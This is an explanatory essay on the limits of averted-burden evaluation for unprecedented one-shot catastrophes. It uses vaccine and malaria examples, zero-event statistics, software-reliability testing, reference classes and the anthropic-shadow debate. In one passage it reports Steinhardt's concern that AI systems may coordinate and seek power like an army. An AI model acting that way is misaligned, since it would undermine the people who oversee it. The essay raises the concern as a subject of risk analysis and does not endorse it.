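# Why averted-burden evaluation breaks down for unprecedented one-shot catastrophes

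## How averted burden is calculated and what the calculation requires

Averted burden is the harm that a programme prevents. Evaluators calculate it by subtracting the harm that occurs with the programme from the harm they would expect without it. They usually measure harm in deaths, cases of illness, or disability-adjusted life-years, which count the years of healthy life lost to disability and early death. Public health researchers have developed the method in detail for vaccines, and funders use their estimates when deciding what to pay for.

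The vaccine figures depend on deaths that occur regularly enough to count, unvaccinated people for comparison, and later years in which to check the estimate. The same subtraction is hard to apply to work against nuclear war or an AI disaster, which also aims to prevent harm, because a catastrophe that has never happened and could happen only once provides none of these.

*How can the public health impact of vaccination be estimated?* (Echeverria-Londono, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the impact of vaccination as D = B_b − B_f, where B_b is the burden in the baseline scenario (no vaccination, or a different level of it) and B_f is the burden in the scenario under assessment. The paper describes the methods of the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, a network of disease-modelling groups that dates from 2016. The modellers simulate the baseline because nobody can observe the same children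 both with and without vaccination in the same year.

*Estimating the impact of vaccination* (Gaythorpe, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the consortium's estimate that vaccination between 2000 and 2019 saved 50 million lives. It also shows how much the total depends on which deaths are counted. For 2000 to 2016, the consortium estimated that vaccination averted 30.2 million deaths if it counted only deaths within those years, and 48.8 million if it followed the people born in those years through their whole lives.

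Echeverria-Londono and colleagues repeat the saying that vaccines are "victims of their own success", because as a disease fades, people stop seeing the benefit of vaccination but still see its drawbacks.

### A recurring case

Suppose that a disease kills 10,000 people a year in some country. Researchers develop a vaccine that prevents 80% of deaths among the people who receive it, and the health service reaches half of those at risk. Without this research, another group would have produced the same vaccine three years later. Then:

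deaths averted = baseline deaths per year × effectiveness × coverage × years gained × share credited

12,000 = 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 × 1

Of the 10,000 people who would have died each year, 5,000 get the vaccine, and 80% of those, or 4,000, survive because of it. Only three years of this count toward the research, since the vaccine would have arrived by then anyway, which gives 12,000 deaths averted. The final 1 means that all 12,000 are attributed to the research and none to, say, the clinics that gave the injections.

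Every number in that line rests on an assumption. Holding the baseline at 10,000 for three years assumes that nothing else would have changed. If the disease was already declining, 12,000 is too high. The Lives Saved Tool, a widely used computer model of deaths among mothers and children, relies on the same assumption. *Using the Lives Saved Tool as part of evaluations* explains that death rates in the model change only when the coverage of some health measure, or another direct influence on mortality, changes.

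Multiplying effectiveness by coverage is also a simplification. It holds when the vaccine has little or no indirect effect, according to *A re-assessment of 4CMenB vaccine effectiveness against serogroup B invasive meningococcal disease*. If vaccination also stops people from passing on the infection, it saves some unvaccinated people, and the true figure is above 4,000 a year.

The timing of vaccination can matter almost as much as the vaccine. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* estimates that vaccination saved more than 58,000 lives among Brazilians over 60 in its first seven months, and that an earlier start would have saved another 47,000.

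The share credited is the least certain number in the calculation. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* attributes 17% of the health gain from a set of cancer interventions to British research. Using 0.17 instead of 1 in the example reduces the 12,000 deaths to 2,040. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle which share is right, and choosing one is closer to setting an accounting rule than to measuring something.

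In *Measuring the impact of global research and development investment*, Christen, Audibert and colleagues (2026) applied the full calculation to Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), a non-profit that develops antimalarial drugs. They started with the sales volume of each drug, subtracted 5% for waste, and for most of the drugs assumed that 75% of treatments reached people who needed them. They then compared each drug with what patients would most likely have received instead, which for injectable artesunate was the older drug quinine. They estimated that MMV's drugs had averted 1.59 million deaths by 2023, for an investment of $2.3 billion. Donors began funding MMV in 2000 and the first averted deaths came in 2012, so an evaluator who counted only deaths already averted would have recorded no benefit for over a decade.

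The team call their estimate conservative because it leaves out every gain after 2023, but their base case gives MMV full credit, and one of them works there. They report $12.99 of benefit per dollar, with an uncertainty interval of 12.92 to 13.06 that covers only uncertainty about treatment and delivery costs. The estimate fell to $8.98 when they assumed that the drugs prevent fewer deaths.

Even so, an evaluator of malaria drugs has data for each step. The baseline comes from a base rate, meaning how often the event has happened per year, per person or per trial. The effect comes from a comparison group, people or places outside the programme whose outcomes are used to estimate what would have happened without it. If deaths later do not fall by roughly the predicted amount, somebody notices and corrects the model. *How within-country inequalities and co-coverage may affect LiST estimates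 of lives saved* refers to numerous such checks, which compare the Lives Saved Tool's estimates with measured falls in mortality, and describes the tool as generally accurate.

The evaluation of RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine in routine use, met all of these requirements. According to CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids*, researchers divided parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi into 158 areas and randomly assigned 79 to start vaccinating in 2019 and the other 79 to start later. More than 26,000 local people reported deaths. After four years, according to LSHTM's *Expert comment*, child deaths in the eligible age groups were 13% lower where the vaccine was available, although only about 70% of eligible children had received the first three doses. The baseline still required some care. Many children die at home without a diagnosis, so the team counted deaths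 from nearly all causes instead of trying to identify those caused by malaria.

Large numbers also make a change in deaths easier to detect. If about 10,000 people die each year independently of one another, chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about 100 (the square root of 10,000). Deaths in epidemics cluster, so the actual variation is larger, but a fall of 4,000 a year would still be easy to see.

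### Unprecedented events and one-shot catastrophes

An event is unprecedented if there are no past instances to count. A catastrophe is one-shot if nobody gets another chance to apply what they learned from it. An event can be one without the other, though people often conflate them. The first outbreak of a new virus is unprecedented, but doctors use what they learn from it to respond better to the second. The impact of a very large asteroid has precedents in the geological record, but it could be one-shot because it could cause human extinction.

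When a catastrophe is unprecedented, the calculation has no baseline because there are no earlier cases to supply a base rate. A one-shot catastrophe also provides no usable feedback, since no further trial follows it.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) splits the first problem further by sorting possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It points out that regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know very well what liver damage is. With frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), there may be some harms that nobody has imagined. An evaluator can try to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that someone has described, but cannot write down even a bad baseline for one that nobody has thought of.

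A one-shot catastrophe can leave survivors. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that after an extinction nobody remains to revise the estimates, because "the evaluator herself is annihilated". She also considers a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Its subjects might understand perfectly well how it came about but be unable to use that knowledge.

| Event | Past instances to count? | A further trial afterwards? |
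|---|---|---|
| An established infectious disease | Yes, every year | Yes |
| Computer security breaches | Yes | Yes |
| The Y2K computer fault | No worldwide case before it | Not of the same date change, though people survived to study it |
| Full-scale nuclear war | No | Depends on how much survives |
| Catastrophic loss of control over AI | No | None if the loss is permanent, which is in dispute |

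Security breaches behave much like diseases. Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model, which adds up the losses from each event over a period and assumes that events occur at a steady average rate. The expected loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss per event. If a firm suffers 20 breaches a year at $50,000 each, and a training scheme cuts the number to 15, the scheme saves $250,000 a year. The firm can check that saving against a few years of records.

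Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would misread 2000 as 1900, is an intermediate case because the date arrived only once, but plenty of people and machines were still there to examine afterward.

Nuclear war is harder to classify. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but nuclear-armed states have never fought a full-scale nuclear war with each other. Whether a nuclear war would be one-shot depends on its size. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and about 0.1% for a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. On those figures, only about one full-scale war in fifty would be one-shot. Survivors of the others could in principle learn from them, but only after enormous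 loss of life.

### A catastrophe that can happen at most once

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a programme reduces its probability from 10% to 9%. Expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number who would die, fall from 800 million to 720 million. So the programme averts 80 million deaths in expectation.

The fall from 10% to 9% is an absolute risk reduction of one percentage point and a relative risk reduction of 10%, since one point is a tenth of the original ten. For children with severe malaria, Christen and colleagues assumed that 10% die on quinine and that artesunate cuts this by 24%, or 2.4 percentage points. For adults, they assumed that 24.1% die on quinine and that artesunate cuts this by 39%, or about 9.4 points. The relative reductions can come from a trial, but calculating lives saved also requires knowing how many patients would have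 died without the new drug.

For catastrophes, this second number is the one in doubt. Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. In a survey of machine-learning researchers cited by Shulman and Thornley, the median estimate was 5%, for a somewhat different outcome. A programme known for certain to remove a tenth of the risk, however large that risk is, would avert 80 million expected deaths if the risk is 10%, 40 million if it is 5%, and 800,000 if it is 0.1%.

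But the bigger problem is that the programme could never avert 80 million deaths. Suppose history could go in a hundred equally likely ways, and the programme never causes a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. In 90 of these histories, there is no catastrophe with or without the programme. In nine, the catastrophe happens despite the programme. In one, the programme prevents it and 8 billion people live. The programme therefore averts no deaths in 99 histories and 8 billion in one, which averages to 80 million.

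People also cannot find out which history they are in. After the danger has passed, the world is intact in 91 of the hundred histories. The programme made no difference in 90 of these and saved everyone in the other, but the world looks the same to the people in all 91. The vaccine programme also runs through only one history, but whereas everyone lives or dies together in a catastrophe, that history contains thousands of separate deaths, so the realised number is close to the expected one.

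Relying mostly on Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. Officials count road deaths every year, so we can check the car figure against next year's total. We can't check the catastrophe figure this way, because Shulman and Thornley mean a global catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, and none has ever happened. They say that long-run frequencies cannot support their estimate, and they rely on near misses, statistical models and trends in technology.

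Judging a programme before the fact (ex ante) is therefore separate from judging it afterwards (ex post). The first judgement is about whether the programme was worth its cost given the evidence at the time, and the second is about what it achieved. For a vaccine the two usually end up close together, and when they don't, the second corrects the first. For the catastrophe programme the second answer is either zero or 8 billion, and we can't find out which. Even if we could, it would be a strange basis for praise or blame. Greaves imagines somebody who helps a stranger across the road and, through a chain of accidents nobody could foresee, brings about a permanent dictatorship a century later. Judged purely by results, that was a terrible act, but it would be unreasonable to blame the helper. It would be just as unreasonable to call a good safety programme worthless because the danger turned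 out not to be real.

The calculation assumes that "10%" means something for an event that can happen at most once, and on one well-known view it doesn't. Understanding Uncertainty's *The frequency interpretation* explains the view that a probability is the share of trials, such as throws of a biased die, in which an event occurs as the number of trials goes towards infinity. A single catastrophe has no such series, so a frequentist must either refuse to give a number or place the catastrophe in a wider class of similar cases, and choosing that class is a notorious problem. On the degree-of-belief view, 10% is how confident a person is, or how confident their evidence justifies them in being. Greaves uses the second version, in which the probability depends on a person's evidence and so can differ between people and change over time. She also leaves room for a more objective kind of chance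 in human affairs, which President Kennedy might have had in mind when he put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The degree-of-belief view lets an evaluator subtract 9% from 10%, but the numbers are hard to check because the world's survival is compatible with both and with nearly any other probability.

To defend the 80 million, an evaluator needs a source for both the 10% baseline and the one-point drop, and has to give other people a reason to trust both. Any kind of evidence should therefore be judged on whether it gives the baseline, whether it gives the change due to the programme, and whether it can be checked afterwards.

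## Event counts and records with no events

Many feared catastrophes have never happened, so their event count is zero. Surgeons face a smaller version of this problem. As keyhole surgery spread, some reported series of operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication missing from a series can still happen to the next patient, and recommended a simple formula for calculating how large the risk could still be.

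### The rule of three and the estimates of Laplace and Jeffreys

Suppose that an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of getting through all n without the event is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck, so the record counts against large values of p. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

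If an event never occurs in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well when n is above 30. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the upper limit for that risk is 1 in 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this calculation, but it can make a side effect look more common than it is.

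The true risk may be far below 3/n. To make a best estimate, an evaluator must first judge which values of p were plausible before the trials began. Laplace's rule treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives 1/(n + 2) as the chance of the event in the next trial. The Jeffreys estimate puts extra weight on values near 0 and near 1 and gives 0.5/(n + 1). Both come from the formula a/(a + b + n), in which a and b are equivalent to imaginary past data with a events in a + b trials. Both a and b are 1 in Laplace's rule and 0.5 in the Jeffreys estimate.

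People choose these starting points because they seem neutral, and the choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that it matters a great deal when there are no events. After ten trials with no events, the 95% upper limit can be anything from almost zero to 24%, depending on which "neutral" starting point the statistician picks. The Laplace and Jeffreys starting points also give even odds that the risk is above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a real hazard.

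Winkler and colleagues prefer to use existing knowledge. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see on a scan, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. But doctors know that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. When the calculation starts from that figure, with some allowance for the new agent being worse, the best estimate after 167 patients without a serious reaction is 0.022%, and the upper limit is 0.11%. Most of the improvement comes from the old agent's record, and an unprecedented catastrophe has no comparable record to start from.

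### Eighty-one years without nuclear weapons used in war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes 81 clean years.

| Method | Formula | Result for n = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (95% upper bound) | 3/n | 3.7% a year |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% a year |
| Jeffreys estimate | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.6% a year |

The gap between the two estimates grows large over long periods. Laplace's assumptions imply a 55% chance that somebody will use nuclear weapons in war in the next hundred years, while Jeffreys's imply 33%.

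If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of 81 years with no event would have been about 1 in 5,000. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, at 0.1% 92%, and at 0.01% 99%. So we can be fairly sure that the average risk was not 10% a year, but the record barely helps us distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, and that difference changes the averted burden tenfold.

The formulas also ignore what the event is. Since 1945 there has been no full-scale nuclear war, and no nuclear war that wiped out humanity, so Laplace's rule gives each of these a probability of 1.2% a year too. They can't all be equally likely, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors. For 100 catastrophes that have not happened in the past 81 years, no two of which could happen in the same year, the rule gives a combined probability of 120% a year.

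*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the problem is the rule's starting assumption. In 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war that year at 50%. Counting in months instead of years would have raised that to 92%. The post suggests 1/(N + M + 2) instead, where N is the number of years without the event and the evaluator picks M so that the risk in the first year is about 1/M. For nuclear war, the evaluator might base M on how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war with each other. With M = 50, the post's illustrative value, and the 77 years since 1949, the estimate is just under 0.8% a year. That seems more sensible than starting from 50%, but the evaluator now has to justify setting M to 50 without any help from the record of years without nuclear war.

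Using the upper bound of 3.7% is not necessarily the safest choice, and Winkler and colleagues describe a case where similar caution backfired. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as a cautious upper bound on the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate gave 5.3%, so the cautious bound had understated her risk.

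A baseline of 3.7% is cautious for a government deciding whether to worry about nuclear war, but generous for an evaluator deciding how much credit to give an arms-control programme. If the programme removes a fixed share of the risk, using 3.7% instead of 0.6% makes it look about six times as valuable.

### Changing conditions

Bringing the upper bound below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without an event, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout, because the rule of three assumes a constant annual probability. Conditions have already changed since 1945, as the number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown from one to nine. The danger has also varied from year to year. If the chance of nuclear war was one in three in 1962, the lower end of Kennedy's range for the Cuban Missile Crisis, and zero in every other year, the average would be 0.4% a year, which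 would be wrong for every year in the record. An observation selection effect may also bias the record, since a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count the years.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have examined how strict "the same conditions" has to be. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) imagine a client who has logs of 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it in a safety-critical product. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^−x per hour, the client needs 3 × 10^x failure-free hours. The logs therefore seem more than enough to show a rate below 1 in 10 million per hour.

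But that holds only if the new product will give the software exactly the same mix of inputs, if the chance of failure stays constant, and if somebody noticed every past failure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar mix is not enough. In some software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, and the software stops doing its normal job. The maker's logs usually omit this mode. If the new product occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time, even though every other input matches the logs. In a real case they describe, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working.

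The requirement that somebody noticed every failure is easy to meet for nuclear war, but not for every kind of harm. When a drug is reported to have had no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

After programmers fix a fault, the cautious approach is to treat the program as new and count only the running time without failures since the fix, according to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, because a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. By that standard, an AI company that replaces its model every few months never builds up a long record for any one model. Even a long record would support only a modest claim. Littlewood notes that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and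 there is no other evidence, an assessor can claim at most an even chance that it will run that long again without failing.

### Ten billion hours of testing

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard than 1 in 1,000 a year. A typical requirement is a one-in-a-billion (10^−9) chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to confirm this by running the software and waiting for it to fail. They assumed a constant failure rate, so the average time to failure is ten hours divided by 10^−9, or about 10^10 hours.

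Testing one copy of the system would take about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but such systems are expensive, and testers can rarely afford more than ten, which would take 114,000 years. Even then, one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. A team assessing the risk of nuclear war can't run copies in parallel at all, because it has only one world to observe.

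Another possible shortcut is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input was 98% after programmers had removed the first bug and 0.08% after the sixth. For software that handles ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement is equivalent to a failure chance of 2.78 × 10^−15 per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet this requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are generous, because they assume that a pattern in the first few bugs also holds for bugs that are billions of times harder to trigger.

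Butler and Finelli also reject backup programs as a solution, because confirming that the backups would not fail together takes just as much testing.

None of this is evidence that the software is unsafe, since it may be extremely reliable without anyone being able to prove so in advance. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability a system achieves from the reliability anyone can demonstrate before it goes into service. He points out that the later safety records of recent civil aircraft supported their engineers' claims, while the engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket were no less competent and turned out to be wrong. Engineers can test more modest claims directly. To be 99% confident that a safety system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they need to see about 46,000 demands without a failure, and they ran a test of that size on the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear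 power station.

If an AI company cannot show that its next model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance may still be that low, but the company's clean record doesn't show that it is. No feasible amount of testing could show it either, so a regulator who demands such a demonstration would have to accept a weaker claim or rely on other kinds of evidence.

### The evidence from one quiet period

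A clean record is weaker still as evidence that a programme worked. Take the programme that would cut the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and suppose nobody is sure whether it does so or has no effect. The period ends and nothing has happened. If the programme worked, the chance of this was 91%, and if it did nothing, the chance was 90%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one explanation over the other:

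0.91 / 0.90 = 1.011

Someone who initially gave the programme a 50% chance of working should multiply their even odds by 1.011 after one quiet period, which raises their confidence to 50.3%. To reach 95%, they would need about 266 quiet periods in a row, all under the same conditions.

A quiet period would be weak evidence even for a programme that would remove the entire 10% risk if it worked. The quiet period would be certain if the programme worked and 90% likely if it did not, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.11, and confidence would rise from 50% to only 52.6%. With a rarer catastrophe, a quiet period would be even weaker evidence, because it would be more likely without a working programme.

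The quiet period is better evidence that there was never any danger than that the programme worked. Quiet was certain if there was no danger, but only 91% likely if the danger was real and the programme cut the risk to 9%. Someone unsure whether the danger is real should therefore doubt it slightly more after each quiet period, and credit the programme with a smaller averted burden.

People can easily read too much into a short record with no events, even when the events are countable. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, gives the example of a hospital that changes how it manages sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The national risk of a preventable death is 1%, and the hospital then sees none among 50 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 6%, so the hospital can't claim an improvement. The paper instead proposes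 a best estimate of 2/(5n), where n is the number of patients, and concludes that the resulting 0.8% suggests a reduction in risk. The evidence for a reduction is weak, because if the risk were still 1%, the hospital would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no preventable deaths in 50 patients. But the hospital can keep counting, and after a few thousand patients it will have a much better estimate of its risk.

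### The reference-class problem

If an event has never happened, an evaluator can count similar events. The set of past cases the evaluator chooses is called the reference class, and different choices can give very different probabilities.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. He then fitted a curve in which the frequency of a catastrophe is proportional to one divided by the share of people killed. For catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, the curve gives a rate of 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance in 25 years.

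There's no particular reason to trust the curve when it is extended to 100% killed, where it gives 0.02% a year. It already fails for smaller catastrophes, predicting an event that kills 0.1% of humanity about once every five years, while Steinhardt's records contain one about every twelve. Whether a disaster kills everyone depends on whether anything stops it before it reaches the last survivors. The rates also depend on the period, because historians probably missed many early catastrophes and the decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm.

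Steinhardt argues that modern technology does not make old base rates meaningless. He says that people have invented many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, so novelty alone should not move an estimate far. He thinks the estimate should move when a technology resembles past causes of catastrophe. He worries about AI because it can copy itself and adapt quickly, like a new pathogen, and because AI systems may coordinate and seek power, like an army. These resemblances are a reason to raise the estimate, but they don't establish by how much.

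Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses several reference classes to estimate how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas, is to cause human extinction by 2070. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The table gives some of the 50-year figures.

| What Freitas-Groff counted | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
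|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 6.69% | 67% |
| Extinction from earlier threatening inventions | 3.94% | 6.33% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.29% | 58.5% |
| Extinction from other known threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.056% |

The second row is a record with no events, since no invention has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys starting point to estimate the probability of such an event, with results from 0.61% to 6.33%. The formula gives roughly these values for 80 and seven harmless inventions, respectively. Grouping similar inventions into one category can reduce the count from 80 to seven, which raises the estimate about tenfold even though the history is the same.

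The case for reference classes rests mainly on their success elsewhere. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case itself. The best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's research also tend to start with a base rate and adjust it. People are bad at judging very small probabilities, and a base rate at least gives them a starting point. A range can also show what a disagreement is about. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at several percent is probably thinking of what humans did to other large animals, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 is probably thinking of asteroids and supernovas. They can then argue about which comparison is better.

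Critics reply that this argument never ends, because each side proposes the reference class that suits it, a habit known as "reference-class tennis", and people choose between classes using the same intuitions that the method was supposed to replace. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class at all. Freitas-Groff accepts that people do this to some extent, but thinks that some classes are still more plausible than others and that the spread of estimates indicates a reasonable range.

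The success of base rates elsewhere also offers limited reassurance, because forecasters learned to trust them on questions that had answers, where they could see which classes had worked and drop the others. Nobody has had that feedback for human extinction. It seems reasonable to use the range to reject extreme claims, such as that the risk is certainly zero or that doom is nearly certain, but using its midpoint as a baseline is much harder to justify.

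Across Freitas-Groff's range of baselines, a programme that removes a tenth of the risk would avert from 80,000 to 133 million expected deaths. An evaluator who settled on one baseline would still need evidence that the programme removes a tenth of the risk, and counts of extinct mammals or recalled cars provide no evidence about whether a safety programme works.

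## What survival itself can show

Someone has to be alive to evaluate a programme afterwards. Suppose the programme that cuts a risk from 10% to 9% is aimed at a catastrophe that would kill everyone. People would survive in 91 of the hundred histories with the programme and in 90 without it, and the evaluators in every one of those histories would report that the catastrophe did not happen. Survivors would report the same thing even if the programme had made the catastrophe more likely.

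This is an observation selection effect, and researchers disagree about whether it makes a record of survival misleading.

### Ćirković's toy model

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks it does. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, considers an enormous volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which on one speculative hypothesis left only about 1,000 people alive. Let P be the probability that such an eruption happens in a given period, and Q the probability that humans survive it. Survivors then find an eruption in their past with probability

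PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that an eruption happens and people survive it, and the denominator is the chance that people are alive at the end of the period, with or without an eruption.

Ćirković sets P, the probability of an eruption, at 0.5 and Q, the probability that people survive one, at 0.1. Among 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true figure is 50%, so survivors who trusted the frequency they saw would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. When Q is zero, no survivors find an eruption in their past, however common eruptions are.

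Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. They conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They think the effect applies to dangers that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, that remain uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mostly from traces on Earth. For example, geologists could never discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have left no humans to find the evidence.

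Even if Ćirković is right, the correction is small for nuclear war. The shadow matters for catastrophes that hardly anyone could survive, but on Ord's figures only about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. If each of those left nobody alive, Q would be 0.98, and with P at 5% the formula gives an underestimate of about 2%, which is much smaller than the sixfold gap between the Jeffreys estimate and the upper bound for the same record.

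### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that the record is a fair guide after all. Ćirković's formula starts with a known P and gives the probability of what survivors will see. An evaluator instead sees the record and wants to estimate P. Thomas points out that she then has to take into account that she would probably have died if P were high.

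Suppose people have lived through eleven periods, only one of which had an eruption. Suppose also that Q is 0.1 and the evaluator is choosing between two values of P, 50% and 9% (one in eleven).

| | If P is 50% | If P is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Survivors are about four times more likely to find just one eruption if P is 50% than if it is 9%, the effect Ćirković noticed. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive if P is 9%. Together, these facts favour 9% by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in eleven coin flips would favour a 9% chance of heads over a 50% chance by the same ratio. Q does not affect this ratio, because once the evaluator knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that none of them was fatal is the same whatever P is.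 With a longer record, she can become confident that P is close to the frequency she observes.

Thomas accuses the other side of noticing that survivors see unusually few eruptions but neglecting a base rate, namely that survivors are mostly found where eruptions are rare.

He compares this with research on diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence that the diet is healthy. If the researcher had picked the same ten people in their youth and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. What our own survival shows depends on which group we resemble.

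Thomas answers by imagining a Martian, Jill, who would be alive whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies Earth's history and could have discovered that everyone there was dead, so for her the survival of life on Earth is clearly evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows all the same facts about eruptions. The only relevant difference is that each knows which of them they are, and it is hard to see how that could change what survival shows about eruptions. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* had reached the same conclusion earlier, though its author was "extremely uncertain" about it.

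### Updating on one's own existence

The anthropic shadow argument holds only if an evaluator treats her own existence as guaranteed, whatever the risk was. Thomas treats human survival as something that could have turned out otherwise, and therefore as evidence. Philosophers have argued for decades, mostly in connection with cosmology, about how to reason from one's own existence, and they have rival rules for doing so.

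Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe the two best-known rules for anthropic reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses that make her own existence more likely. Safe worlds go on producing people for longer, so this rule supports Thomas's conclusion. Awkwardly, it also favours any theory on which the universe contains a great many people, even before any astronomical evidence is considered.

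Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she had been picked at random from a group of observers. Her answer can depend on who belongs to the group, which is another reference-class problem. The assumption also takes her existence for granted, and Brewer and colleagues point out that her starting probabilities must therefore already account for it. An evaluator who skips that step discards the evidence of survival and ends up with the anthropic shadow.

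Treating oneself as a random pick from everyone in the world favours smaller populations. Thomas gives the example of someone who is unsure whether the world contains 10 people or 100. Learning which person he is favours the smaller world by a factor of ten, because he had a one-in-ten chance of being that person there and a one-in-a-hundred chance in the larger world. Applied to the future, the same reasoning suggests that humanity will end sooner than the physical evidence implies. The self-indication assumption cancels this effect by favouring the larger world by the same factor, since that world had ten times as many chances to include him.

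Thomas does not base his case on either rule. He thinks people should match their confidence to the known chances in ordinary situations, and should not worry much about what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. He admits that this is contentious, but his position seems stronger than the alternative, which has the strange implication that a person's confidence that a fair coin will land heads depends on how many people will live as a result of the flip.

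If he is right, an evaluator can make the small update from a quiet period. If survival were guaranteed for anyone writing an evaluation, quiet would be certain whether or not the programme worked. The likelihood ratio would then be exactly 1 instead of 1.011, and even 266 quiet periods in a row would be no evidence that the programme worked. For a single period, though, the dispute is over whether an evaluator's confidence should be 50.3% or 50%, so funders do not need to settle the philosophy of self-location.

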